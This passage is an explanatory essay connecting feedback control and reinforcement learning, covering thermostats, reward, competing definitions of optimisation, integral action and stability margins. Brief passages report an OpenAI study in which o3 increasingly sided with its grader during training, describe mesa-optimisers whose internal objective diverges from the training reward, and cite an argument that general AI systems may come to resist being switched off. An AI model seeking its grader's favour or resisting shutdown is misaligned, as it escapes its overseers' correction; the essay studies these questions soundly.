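# Regulation, Reinforcement Learning and Goals: How Control Systems and Trained Agents Hold a Target Despite Disturbances

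## Feedback loops and reinforcement learning in brief

Regulation means keeping some quantity near a chosen value while outside influences push it away. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, an autopilot regulates the path of an aircraft, and an animal's body regulates its own temperature and salt content. Some newer regulators are produced by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by researchers from both fields, describes control engineering and reinforcement learning as working on the same problem of choosing a sequence of actions so that a changing system behaves as desired. The two fields differ in their terminology and habits.

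### Once round the loop

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* opens with the example of a house with a gas furnace and a thermostat in the living room. It is 50°F outside, and the thermostat has held the room at 55°F overnight. At 6 a.m. its setting steps up to 65°F. The thermostat compares the setting with a sensor's reading of the room temperature and, since the room is ten degrees too cold, opens the furnace's gas valve. Heat enters the house faster than it leaks out through the walls and roof, so the room warms. When the reading climbs a little above 65°F, the valve closes. The room then cools until the reading falls a little below 65°F and the valve opens again, so the temperature cycles in a narrow band around the setting. If somebody opens a door or the wind picks up, the room cools faster and the furnace comes on sooner, even though the thermostat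 measures only the temperature.

The room temperature is the *controlled variable*, and 65°F is its *target value*, which engineers also call the set point. The difference between them is the *error*. The thermostat is the *controller*, the part that turns measurements into actions. The furnace and house are the *environment*, which is whatever the controller acts on (control engineers call it the "plant"). A *disturbance* is anything other than the controller's actions that changes the controlled variable, such as the wind or the open door.

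This is a feedback loop because the thermostat's switching changes the temperature, which in turn changes the switching. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook, defines feedback as an interaction in which two or more changing systems influence each other. Engineers call this *closed-loop* control, and the loop becomes open if it is broken at any point.

A heater on a timer is an *open-loop* controller. It runs from six to eight every morning whatever the temperature. With well-chosen hours, the room is comfortable on an ordinary day, but cold in a frost and stuffy in a warm spell.

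The textbook chapter compares open-loop and closed-loop control using a car's cruise control. Suppose that each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5 mph. An open-loop controller sets the throttle to the desired speed divided by ten. At a desired speed of 65 mph, the car goes 65 mph on the flat, 60 mph on a 1% grade and 55 mph on a 2% grade. A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and opens the throttle by ten degrees for every mile per hour of error. That ratio is its *gain*, the strength of its response to a given error. On the 1% grade, this car goes about 64.3 mph. The grade slows it by about 0.05 mph relative to its speed on the flat, 101 times less than under open-loop control.

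Feedback also makes up for a designer's mistakes. If a tired engine yields only 9 mph per degree of throttle, the open-loop car drops to 58.5 mph on the flat while the closed-loop car still does 64.3. It never quite reaches 65, because this controller opens the throttle only in response to an error, so some error has to remain. (Integral action, a response to accumulated past error, can remove the remainder.)

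A feedback loop holds its sensor's reading steady, which may not be what people care about. In the chapter's example, a thermostat is placed near a fireplace, and a person in the study freezes while the reading stays on target. The chapter also retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch was dangerously hot.

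### The same loop with rewards

Reinforcement learning divides the feedback loop into time steps. At each step the environment is in some *state*, a description of everything about it that affects what happens next. The controller, here called a *policy*, takes the state as input and outputs an *action*. The environment then produces a *reward*, which is a single number, and moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and usually chance. A policy can be as simple as a table listing one action for each state, or it can be a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*.

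The quantity that training tries to make large is the *return*, the total reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is near 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as present ones. Because the return includes future rewards, an action that lowers the reward now can still be the best one if it leads to better states later.

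Control engineers often start with equations for the environment. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) presents reinforcement learning as the same optimisation problem with those equations unknown, so the learner has to probe the environment. Someone picks a policy, runs it for a number of steps in a simulator or on a real machine, and records the states, actions and rewards. An algorithm uses the record to choose a better policy, and the cycle repeats. Nobody tells the learner which action was correct. In an example from Vernade and colleagues, the learner controls the Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot with six joints, and is rewarded for running. One network, the critic, estimates the return that follows from each action, and a second, the actor, shifts towards actions with higher estimates. The robot moves randomly at first and can run after about 200,000 steps.

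The thermostat fits this description without strain. Its state is the room temperature T, together with the outdoor temperature and anything else that affects how fast the room cools. Its actions are "valve open" and "valve shut". For the reward, take minus the squared error:

reward = −(T − 65)²

The reward is 0, its maximum, at 65°F. It is −1 at 64°F or 66°F, and −9 at 62°F or 68°F. If the room is at 62, 64 and 65°F on three successive steps, the rewards are −9, −1 and 0, and with γ = 0.9 their discounted sum is −9.9. If the room stays at 62°F for all three steps, the sum is −24.39. A learner that began by operating the valve at random would get poor returns when the room ran hot or cold, and should end up with a rule close to the thermostat's.

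Vernade and colleagues match the two vocabularies term by term. These are the main pairs, with the heated room added:

| Control engineering | Reinforcement learning | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| plant | environment | furnace and house |
| controller | policy | the thermostat's switching rule |
| control input | action | valve open or shut |
| disturbance | often implicit in the chance part of the next state | wind, an open door |
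| cost, to minimise | reward, to maximise (the cost with its sign reversed) | minus the squared error |
| cost-to-go | value, the expected return from a state | expected future errors, squared, discounted and negated |

The distinction between open and closed loops also applies to reinforcement learning. A fixed list of actions worked out in advance is open-loop, like the timer. Recht searches over policies instead of lists because the disturbances are random, and a controller that observes the state before acting can keep correcting for them. A trained policy that takes in the current state is therefore a feedback controller.

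The real difference between the two cases is that the training program changes the policy in response to the reward, whereas the thermostat never receives one. The formula above is an outsider's way of grading the thermostat.

### Training process, trained policy, coupled system

People say "the agent" for several different things, and claims that hold for one of them can be false of another.

The *training process* is the program that runs the trials and changes the policy's parameters. It is itself a slow feedback loop, with reward as its measurement and parameter changes as its actions. The *trained policy* is the resulting rule for choosing actions from inputs, usually with its parameters frozen. The *coupled system* is that policy joined to an environment. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a paper on balancing a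 pole on a moving cart, notes in passing that the policy serves as feedback control and that policy and environment together determine the next state. If the policy π picks action π(s) in state s, and f is the rule by which the environment changes, the next state is f(s, π(s)) plus any disturbance.

A controller's ability to hold a target depends on the system it is connected to. A thermostat regulates nothing until it is wired to a furnace, and if the furnace is undersized, the thermostat can't hold the temperature on the coldest day of the year, when the house loses heat faster than the furnace can supply it. Vernade and colleagues showed the same dependence in a trained agent. They froze the Half-Cheetah's policy and, partway through its deployment, halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. Performance fell sharply even though the policy's parameters had not changed.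 It recovered when the policy's output went to an added low-level controller that kept adjusting itself to the changed joints.

The distinction also affects what counts as an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that something is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. Suppose somebody rebuilds a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy.

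Their test is stricter than regulation. A thermostat can correct for an open window because the window changes the temperature but not the effect of the furnace, whereas the rebuilt heater reverses the effect of the action. The qualifier "in general" also matters, because a policy with memory can respond differently after a change even though its parameters stay fixed. Recht's definition allows for such policies, since it makes a policy a function of all past states and actions.

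Reward also belongs mainly to training. A frozen policy whose only input is the state receives no reward, and further argument is needed to show that it pursues reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* imagines an AI that training has reinforced for picking up trash, and that correctly understands that pressing a certain button would trigger the reinforcement. The essay argues that training has given the AI no reason to press the button, because it has strengthened thoughts about trash and none about obtaining reinforcement.

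Although training need not produce a reward-seeking agent, there is evidence that it sometimes produces something like one. Researchers at OpenAI took snapshots of the company's o3 language model during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They then trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader liked a certain feature of the output and a rival authority disliked it; in the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much the two copies differed in the grader's favour, and found that the model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Unlike a language model, though, a policy whose only input is a temperature receives no information about its grader and so cannot take it into account.

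### Holding a value and pushing it up

Reinforcement learning always maximises return, but depending on the reward, this can mean holding a quantity near a target or driving it as high as possible. With the thermostat's reward, a policy maximises return by keeping the temperature in the middle of its range. A robot whose reward at each step is its forward speed has no target speed, so training generally pushes it to move as fast as it can.

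A reward like the thermostat's can also be defined for animals. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) defines an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and the set point, and the reward of an event as the fall in drive that it brings. A meal therefore gives a positive reward to a hungry animal and a negative one to an overfed animal, whereas a reward of one point per mouthful would stay positive however much the animal had eaten. With this definition, maximising the discounted sum of rewards is equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of deviations. The equivalence depends on discounting. Without it, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so a slow return to the set point scores as well as a quick one.

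The value a system holds can also differ from the target written into its reward. Control engineers commonly penalize action as well as error. Suppose it is 50°F outside, each degree the room is kept above that takes one unit of fuel per step, and each unit subtracts 2 points from the reward. Holding the room at the target of 65°F then earns −30 a step, all from fuel. Holding it at 64°F earns −29, with −1 for error and −28 for fuel. Holding it at 63°F earns −30 again, with −4 for error and −26 for fuel. If we ignore discounting, the best policy therefore holds the room at 64°F.

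A steady reading also doesn't prove that anything is regulating the temperature. If the gas valve jams open, the room still settles at the temperature where heat leaks out as fast as it comes in. If the night then turns ten degrees colder, the room ends up about ten degrees colder too, while a working thermostat with a large enough furnace would have kept it near 65°F. Steadiness despite a disturbance is therefore better evidence of regulation than steadiness alone. But the wall thermostat passes that test, and few people would say that it wants a warm room. A trained policy may pass it as well, with a far more complicated mechanism and a history of reward behind it. What can we conclude about a system's goals when it keeps something steady?

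## Definitions of optimisation that include both search and control

It is hard to say what would count as a thermostat's goal, so several researchers have started from *optimisation* instead, meaning any process that brings about outcomes ranking high by some standard. A thermostat holding 65°F might count, and so might a program searching for the best chess move. Definitions differ on whether the thermostat qualifies. Some are based on the outcome, others on how the system responds to a disturbance, and one on the algorithm inside the system.

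### Improbable outcomes

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring optimisation by how unlikely the result would be by chance. The measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimising. Let p be the total baseline probability of all outcomes ranked at least as high as the one that occurred. Then

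optimisation power = log₂(1/p) bits

If only one of 1,024 equally likely outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, the optimisation power is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, gives the example of reaching the second-best outcome out of eight. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the probability of getting one of them is 2/8 and the power is 2 bits.

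Suppose an unheated room is equally likely to end up at any whole temperature from 33 to 96°F, and its owner prefers temperatures closer to 65. A thermostat that brings the room to exactly 65 achieves 6 bits of optimisation, because only one of the 64 possible outcomes is that good. Bringing the room to 64 achieves about 4.4 bits, because three outcomes (64, 65 and 66) are at least that good. On a mild day, when the unheated room would have ended up somewhere from 62 to 69, the same thermostat achieves only 3 bits by reaching 65, because the baseline now has only eight outcomes.

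The preference ordering is also a problem, because any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if somebody decides afterwards that it was the preferred one. To prevent this, Yudkowsky requires that attributing preferences to a system shorten the total description of what happens, including the description of the preferences. Naming one particular sequence as preferred fails this test because it takes as long as listing the flips. A commenter on the essay pointed out that even a fair score can mislead. If any optimiser that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none was at work, although chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

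A preference ordering also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explores fixes that use a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, like Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures, so changing either should not change the score. Measuring utility upwards from the worst outcome meets this requirement, but then adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can change the score. The review found no measure free of such faults.

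An obvious baseline for judging whether a system optimises is what would have happened without it. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argues against definitions that use this baseline. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far better than no cap would, but hardly anyone would call the cap an optimiser. Filan's later essay, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, argues that the same definitions also miss real optimisers. If a house has a backup thermostat that takes over when the main one fails, removing the main thermostat makes no difference to the temperature, even though the main thermostat was regulating it.

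### A basin and its edges

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimisation in terms of an *optimising system*, which tends to move into a *target set* of states from anywhere in a larger *basin of attraction*. It still tends to reach the target set despite *perturbations* along the way. These include disturbances such as an open door and changes to the controller itself, such as a cut wire.

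Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2 and positive otherwise. The program starts with an estimate of 1. At each step it computes the slope at the current estimate, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies it by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result from the estimate. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program stops when the slope is almost zero.

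Now suppose that somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference with a variable they depend on. This one often recovers, but the result depends on the new number:

| New estimate | Estimate one step later | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.916 | 1.414 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −1.414 |
| 0 | none: the program stops | 0 |
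| 20 | −11.84 | −1.414 |
| 30 | −77.76 | none: the estimates grow without limit |

The function has a small peak at 0, where the slope is zero, so the program stops there as it would at a minimum. An estimate of 0.0001 would move slowly away from the peak and reach 1.414 after more than a thousand steps. At 30 the slope is so steep that the program overshoots to −77.76, and then to about 1,802.

Each step multiplies the estimate, x, by 1.008 − 0.004x². The estimates grow without limit if that multiplier is below −1, which happens when x² is greater than 502, or x is beyond about ±22.4. A step size of 0.0001 would move this threshold to about ±70.7 but slow progress near the root. Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number, which isn't true of this program.

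Whether −1 is inside the basin depends on the choice of target set. If the target set contains only 1.414, overwriting the estimate with −1 moves the system permanently out of the basin. If it contains both roots, −1 is inside the basin and the program still reaches the target set, at −1.414.

A ball in a valley is also an optimising system by this definition. The basin is the valley, the target set is the lowest point, and the ball returns there after a push. But a barrier across the slope will stop it, and a cube in its place would not roll. Flint then adds a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom. A capable robot lifts the ball over the barrier and deals with many other obstacles, so the system has the same target set but withstands more kinds of perturbation. The robot also adds weaknesses, since a cut wire disables it and one flipped sign in its code could make it carry the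 ball to the highest point instead. Flint considers both valleys optimising systems, but the one with the robot optimises more strongly.

Flint compares optimising systems along three dimensions. *Robustness* is how many kinds of perturbation a system withstands, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set and leave it just as good at reaching it.

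The square-root program is robust to many changes in its estimate but not to changes in its step size. If the step size is set to 0, the estimate stops changing. The program is easy to retarget, since replacing the constant 2 with 3 makes the estimate converge to about 1.732. A thermostat is easy to distinguish from the house it controls, and a small turn of its dial retargets the system, whereas a ball in a valley has no dial. Whether a trained network contains anything like a dial is a question for people who study its internals. A tree can grow back after somebody cuts it off at the base, but no single part of it does the growing. Making it grow leaves of a different shape would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

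Flint's definition is broad enough to include even the house with the jammed gas valve. If somebody opens a door for ten minutes and then shuts it, the room returns to its old temperature, so the house has a basin and a target set. Yet nothing is regulating the temperature, and a colder night still makes the room colder. A system can meet the definition just by recovering from brief disturbances, which is easier than holding a value against a steady one.

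Flint's definition applies to the whole coupled system, and Kenton and colleagues point out that it leaves open which part is the agent and which is the environment. Flint doesn't expect that question to always have an answer. A person with no liver would earn no money, but it would be odd to call the liver an optimiser of income. Flint compares asking which part does the optimising to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The definition therefore can't settle whether a target belongs to a trained policy or only to the policy and its environment together.

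### Selection and control

The square-root program and the thermostat both meet Flint's definition, although they work differently. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of process. A *selection* process tries options, scores them and keeps the best. The square-root program is close to this. It can go through thousands of poor estimates without harm, since only the last one matters. A *control* process gets only one run. For example, a heat-seeking missile flies a single path, each turn changes which turns remain possible, and nobody can tell how good the path was until it is too late to fly another.

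Yudkowsky's measure suits selection better than control. A selection process has an explicit list of options and an explicit score, so one can compare its choice with a random pick. Demski observes that with a controller, someone has to imagine the paths it did not take and judge how likely each would have been. This is the same problem as choosing the baseline for the heated room.

Demski uses a series of examples to ask when a controller becomes an agent. A bottle cap has no sensors or actuators. A thermostat senses an error and corrects it. Plants resemble very complicated thermostats, with no target written down inside them. A guided missile may use a simple model to track its target but still steer by a fixed formula, without comparing alternative routes (Demski isn't sure how real missiles do it). A chess program has to control the course of one actual game, and it searches through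 many possible games before each move. Demski finds the chess program clearly agent-like but suspects that agency begins earlier in the series.

A controller can contain a selection process, as the chess program does. Such a controller searches in a model of its environment, so the plan that is best in the model can still fail in the environment if the model is wrong. Selection can also produce controllers, as evolution produced animals and reinforcement learning produces policies. And a search can contain a controller. When each trial takes a long time, choosing what to try next is a control problem, because nobody can recover the time used on a bad trial.

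The boundary between search and control is not always clear. A gambler facing a row of slot machines can pull any lever at any time, as in a search, but loses money on every bad pull, as in control. Demski considered defining selection as the case where only the final result matters, but then gave natural selection as a counterexample and ended the essay still somewhat confused about the distinction.

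The essay responded to a narrower definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. This definition depends on the system's algorithm, not its behaviour. The bottle cap is therefore not an optimiser, although the person who designed it is, because they searched through possible ways of keeping water in a bottle.

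An ordinary thermostat also fails to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. It has an explicit target, the setting on its dial, but it doesn't generate or score alternatives. It compares two temperatures and switches the furnace valve by a fixed rule. Every minute, a second controller might predict the next temperature with the valve open and with it shut, score both predictions by their distance from 65°F, and pick the better option. This controller would be an optimiser under their definition, even if it switched the furnace at exactly the same moments as the thermostat. Under Flint's definition, the heated house would be an optimising system with either controller.

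Hubinger and colleagues limited their definition to systems that search because they were concerned about trained networks that run searches of their own, which they named *mesa-optimisers*. The objective used in such a search need not match the reward used in training. In their example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might come to search for routes to red things, and nobody would notice until it met a blue door. They distinguished this internal objective from the *behavioural objective*, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Arguably even a brick has a behavioural objective, but it is useless because it only restates how the brick behaves.

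Researchers have questioned whether search should define optimisation. Replying under Demski's essay, one of the paper's co-authors argued, with fairly low confidence, that a system that searches should still choose well by its own objective when its inputs are very different from before, whereas a controller that doesn't search seems more likely to stop working. Demski answered that a controller like the missile, with an explicit model and an explicit objective but no search, might also be simple enough for training to produce. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. Filan, looking back on the bottle cap essay, still favoured looking inside the system, and called agency "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

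### Objections to the basin definition

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted under Flint's essay, objected that the definition mostly restates the standard mathematical idea of an *attractor*, a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and stays near after a slight disturbance. Kosoy argued that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system still inside its basin will head for its target set anyway. Flint had already described the two concepts as very close. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, accepts that attractors are therefore optimisers and describes agents as the more interesting kind.

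*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses another way to exclude a ball in a bowl, proposed by Heylighen (2023), who also explains goal-directedness by basins of attraction but restricts it to systems far from equilibrium. This restriction excludes the ball and keeps human beings, but it also excludes the creatures the 2026 paper studies, which are moving patterns in a simulation called Lenia. They meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness but have no obvious variable for energy.

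Kosoy's second objection was that Flint's definition leaves out learning. In Kosoy's view, an agent can steer any environment in a whole class towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A thermostat does a little of this, since the same model works in many houses. But it fails if somebody has rebuilt the heater to cool the house, whereas a learner could discover the change from the falling temperature. Kosoy argued that, under a definition without learning, a pandemic and runaway global warming are optimising systems just as a dangerous AI is, although they need very different remedies. When another reader, Richard Ngo, raised the similar case of adding a big black hole to a galaxy, Flint agreed that the result was an optimising system and said that the definition was therefore not yet a very good account of agency.

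John Wentworth objected that the definition requires optimisation to happen over time, whereas some programs find a minimum in one step. A program can minimise (x − 3)², for instance, by setting the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solving to get x = 3, so there are no successive estimates to disturb. Flint replied that such methods are rare in practice and often contain a hidden loop. Even the quadratic formula contains a square root, which a computer finds by repeatedly improving an estimate. Wentworth answered that the loop then optimises a subproblem, whose objective may differ from that of the whole problem.

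Another reader tried to save the definition by treating whatever the computer's output memory held beforehand as the starting state, so that every starting state leads to the right answer. Wentworth pointed out that this would make any deterministic program that outputs something an optimiser, and the reader more or less accepted this. I-step algebra also involves no search through options, so the example is a problem for Hubinger and colleagues' definition too.

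Flint requires the target set to be small relative to the basin, and uses this requirement to exclude the bottle cap. With the cap on, the basin and the target set are both "all the water inside the bottle", and a drop placed outside doesn't go back in. In comments a colleague posted under the essay, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory objected that whether something counts as an optimising system depends on how one chooses the sets. Flint says a satellite is not an optimising system, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. But drag gradually brings satellites down, so if the target set is "wreckage on the ground", a satellite resembles a ball in a valley. If it has thrusters that restore its orbit, one can make the orbit the target set and count the drag as a perturbation.

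Measuring the sets does not solve the problem either, because a trivial program can score higher just by using a larger variable. A program that keeps setting a variable to 0 scores 10 bits if the variable can hold 1,024 values, since it reduces those possibilities to one. If the variable has 64 binary digits, the same program scores 64 bits. A commenter who raised this example under the essay suggested also counting how many other systems would reach the same target set.

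Some aims have no target set. Ngo's example was travelling as fast as possible, where there is always a higher speed to reach. Flint agreed but was wary of replacing the target set with an ordering of states from worse to better, arguing that any system would look like an optimiser under some ordering. Ngo doubted this and gave the example of a rock in a box. If somebody moves the rock out, nothing else happens, so the only ordering that seems to fit ranks all states equally. Flint accepted the point. For target sets, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimisation by the size of the target set relative to the basin. The rock scores zero because its two sets are the same size. Flint had no equivalent measure for orderings.

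An observer can also choose the target after seeing the behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which one can say is its goal. The paper argues that in nearly all cases, whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary reference point. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness has no objective measure and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. These arguments apply to the choice of target. Once someone has fixed the target set and the perturbations, whether the system returns to that set is a matter of fact, as it was for the square-root program at 3 and at 30.

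The choice of perturbations matters for safety as well. Commenting on Flint's essay, Rohin Shah sketched an argument that as AI systems become more general, people will give them more economically useful tasks, and the systems will also withstand more kinds of perturbation, possibly including attempts to switch them off. Flint's definition allows for this but doesn't imply it, because a system can be robust in some respects and fragile in others. For example, the robot in the valley can get the ball past a barrier but stops working if somebody cuts a wire.

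## What mathematics says about feedback: how it cancels disturbances and where it fails

For simple systems, a few lines of algebra show which disturbances a controller can withstand. Take a room that should stay at 65°F on a day when it is also 65°F outside, and let x be the error in degrees above the target. Heat leaking through the walls shrinks the error at a rate of x degrees per hour. Sunlight is a disturbance, d, that warms the room by 5 degrees per hour. A machine that can heat or cool changes the temperature by u degrees per hour, with negative u for cooling. Then

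rate of change of x = −x + u + d

With the machine off, u is 0 and the error stops changing when x reaches 5, so the room settles at 70°F.

### Proportional and integral action

A *proportional* controller sets u = −Kx, where K is its gain. The rate of change becomes −(1 + K)x + d, which is zero when

x = d/(1 + K)

The steady-state error is therefore 1 degree for K = 4 and 0.5 degrees for K = 9. As with the cruise control, no finite gain brings it to zero.

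Raising the gain works well in this room, but most environments respond more slowly. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) simulate an environment with three such lags in a row. When the target value steps up, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17% of the step. The controlled variable also oscillates more as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

*Integral action* removes the steady-state error without a high gain. The controller keeps a stored term, z, which grows at a rate proportional to the error, and subtracts it from the action:

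u = −Kx − z
rate of change of z = 4x

The stored term stops changing only when x is 0. The error stays at 0 only if the action cancels the sunlight exactly, so z must equal 5. The controller has no sensor for sunlight, but its stored term ends up equal to the disturbance. With K = 4, and with the sun coming out at hour 0, the two controllers compare as follows:

| Hours | Error, proportional only | Error, with integral action | Stored term z |
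|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 4.96 |

The result doesn't depend on the details of the room. Åström and Murray show that if the action and the error both settle at constant values, the error must settle at zero, because a constant nonzero error would keep changing the stored term and therefore the action. Their proof doesn't require the environment to be linear or to stay the same over time. The controller doesn't need a value for the machine's strength either. If the machine delivers only half the cooling it should, z settles at 10 instead of 5. Controllers of this type are common in industry. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, where 94.4% of the controllers combined proportional and integral action.

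The proof assumes that the loop settles, so it doesn't cover every disturbance. If the sunlight strengthens by 1 degree per hour every hour, z must keep growing at that rate, so 4x must equal 1 and an error of 0.25 degrees remains. Removing that error too would require a second stored term, in line with a general result called the internal model principle.

*PID Control* (Åström and Hägglund, 2020) points out that the feedback loop also breaks when a machine runs at full power, because its output no longer responds to the controller. Suppose the machine can cool by at most 3 degrees per hour. On a sunny day the error then settles at 2 degrees, after which the stored term z grows by 8 every hour. After ten hours z is about 73. When the sun sets, the machine keeps cooling at full power for six and a half hours while z falls, and the room ends up almost 3 degrees too cold. Engineers call this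 *windup* and prevent it by holding the stored term close to the machine's limit.

### What delay costs

Delay can turn a good controller into a bad one. Suppose that a controller acts once per time step and removes a fraction k of the error, with no disturbance:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k x(t) = (1 − k) x(t)

The error shrinks if 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, so k must lie between 0 and 2. When k is between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots the target, but by less than the previous error. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the error before it, so the swings grow.

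Now suppose that the controller receives each reading one step late:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k x(t − 1)

The table starts with an error of 8, which was also 8 one step before.

| k | Reading | Error at successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | current | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | one step old | 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8 |
| 1.5 | current | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 |
| 1.5 | one step old | 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29, 8 |
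| 0.5 | one step old | 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0 |

With k = 1 and a current reading, the controller removes the whole error in one step. If the reading is old, the controller removes the error and then subtracts 8 again, because the reading is still 8. The second correction creates an error of −8, which the controller also corrects too late, and the cycle repeats every six steps.

We can find the limit on k by looking for solutions in which the error is multiplied by a fixed number λ at each step. This requires λ² − λ + k = 0. For k above 1/4, both values of λ are complex numbers of size √k, so the error oscillates and its swings scale by √k per step, dying away only if k is below 1. For k between 0 and 1/4, both values lie between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks without oscillating. The loop is therefore stable for k between 0 and 1, half the range for current readings. Longer delays lower the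 upper limit further, to about 0.62 for readings two steps late and 0.15 for readings ten steps late.

### Gain margin and phase margin

The *gain margin* is the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. With readings one step late, the limit is k = 1, so a loop with k = 0.5 has a gain margin of 2. Engineers often give the margin in decibels, 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor, so a factor of 2 is about 6 decibels. Some loops also become unstable when the gain falls, so they also have a lower gain margin, which measures how far the gain can fall.

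The *phase margin* measures how much extra delay a feedback loop can tolerate. If an engineer cuts the loop at one point and feeds in a sine wave, the wave comes back with a different size and some lag, expressed as an angle where 360° is a full cycle. A prompt correction opposes the error, but one that arrives half a cycle late, at 180°, adds to it. If the wave also returns at its original size, the oscillation sustains itself when the loop is closed. The phase margin is the extra lag needed to reach 180° at the frequency where the wave returns at its original size.

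In the sunlit room with K = 4 and no integral action, that frequency corresponds to one cycle every 97 minutes. The lag there is about 75.5°, so the phase margin is 104.5°, or 28 minutes of the cycle. The loop becomes unstable if its readings are more than 28 minutes late. With K = 9 the phase margin is still 96°, but the cycle lasts only 42 minutes, so a delay of more than 11 minutes makes the loop unstable. Raising K from 4 to 9 halves the steady-state error but reduces the delay the loop can tolerate by more than half.

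### Optimal controllers and Doyle's counterexample

The *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, is a widely used design method with generous margins built in. It minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared actions, and the negative of this sum can serve as a reward. The method assumes that the controller measures the entire state and that the environment is linear, meaning that the effects of separate influences add up and doubling an influence doubles its effect. In the sunlit room, K = 4 is the LQR gain if squared error counts 24 times as much as squared action.

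In continuous time, every such regulator with a single action has a phase margin of at least 60°. Its gain can rise without limit, or fall to just above half (a 6-decibel reduction), without making the loop unstable. The lecture notes *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* explain why geometrically. The returning wave at each frequency can be drawn as a point in a plane, with its size as the distance from the origin and its lag as an angle. The dangerous point is −1, where the wave returns at its original size and half a cycle late. For an LQR, the curve formed by these points stays at least 1 away from −1. A point on the curve with size 1 must therefore be at least 60° from −1, since at a distance of exactly 1 it would form an equilateral triangle with −1 and the origin. If the curve crosses the negative axis, it crosses at −2 or beyond, so only a reduction to half the gain or less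 could bring that crossing to −1.

Controllers rarely measure the entire state, however. They usually estimate it with a *Kalman filter*, a program that combines noisy measurements with a model of the environment. An LQR that acts on these estimates is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG, controller. It is optimal for its model and stable if the model is correct. In 1978 John Doyle showed by a counterexample that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

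Doyle's environment has two state variables, and the sensor measures only one of them:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + m u + w
measurement = x₁ + v

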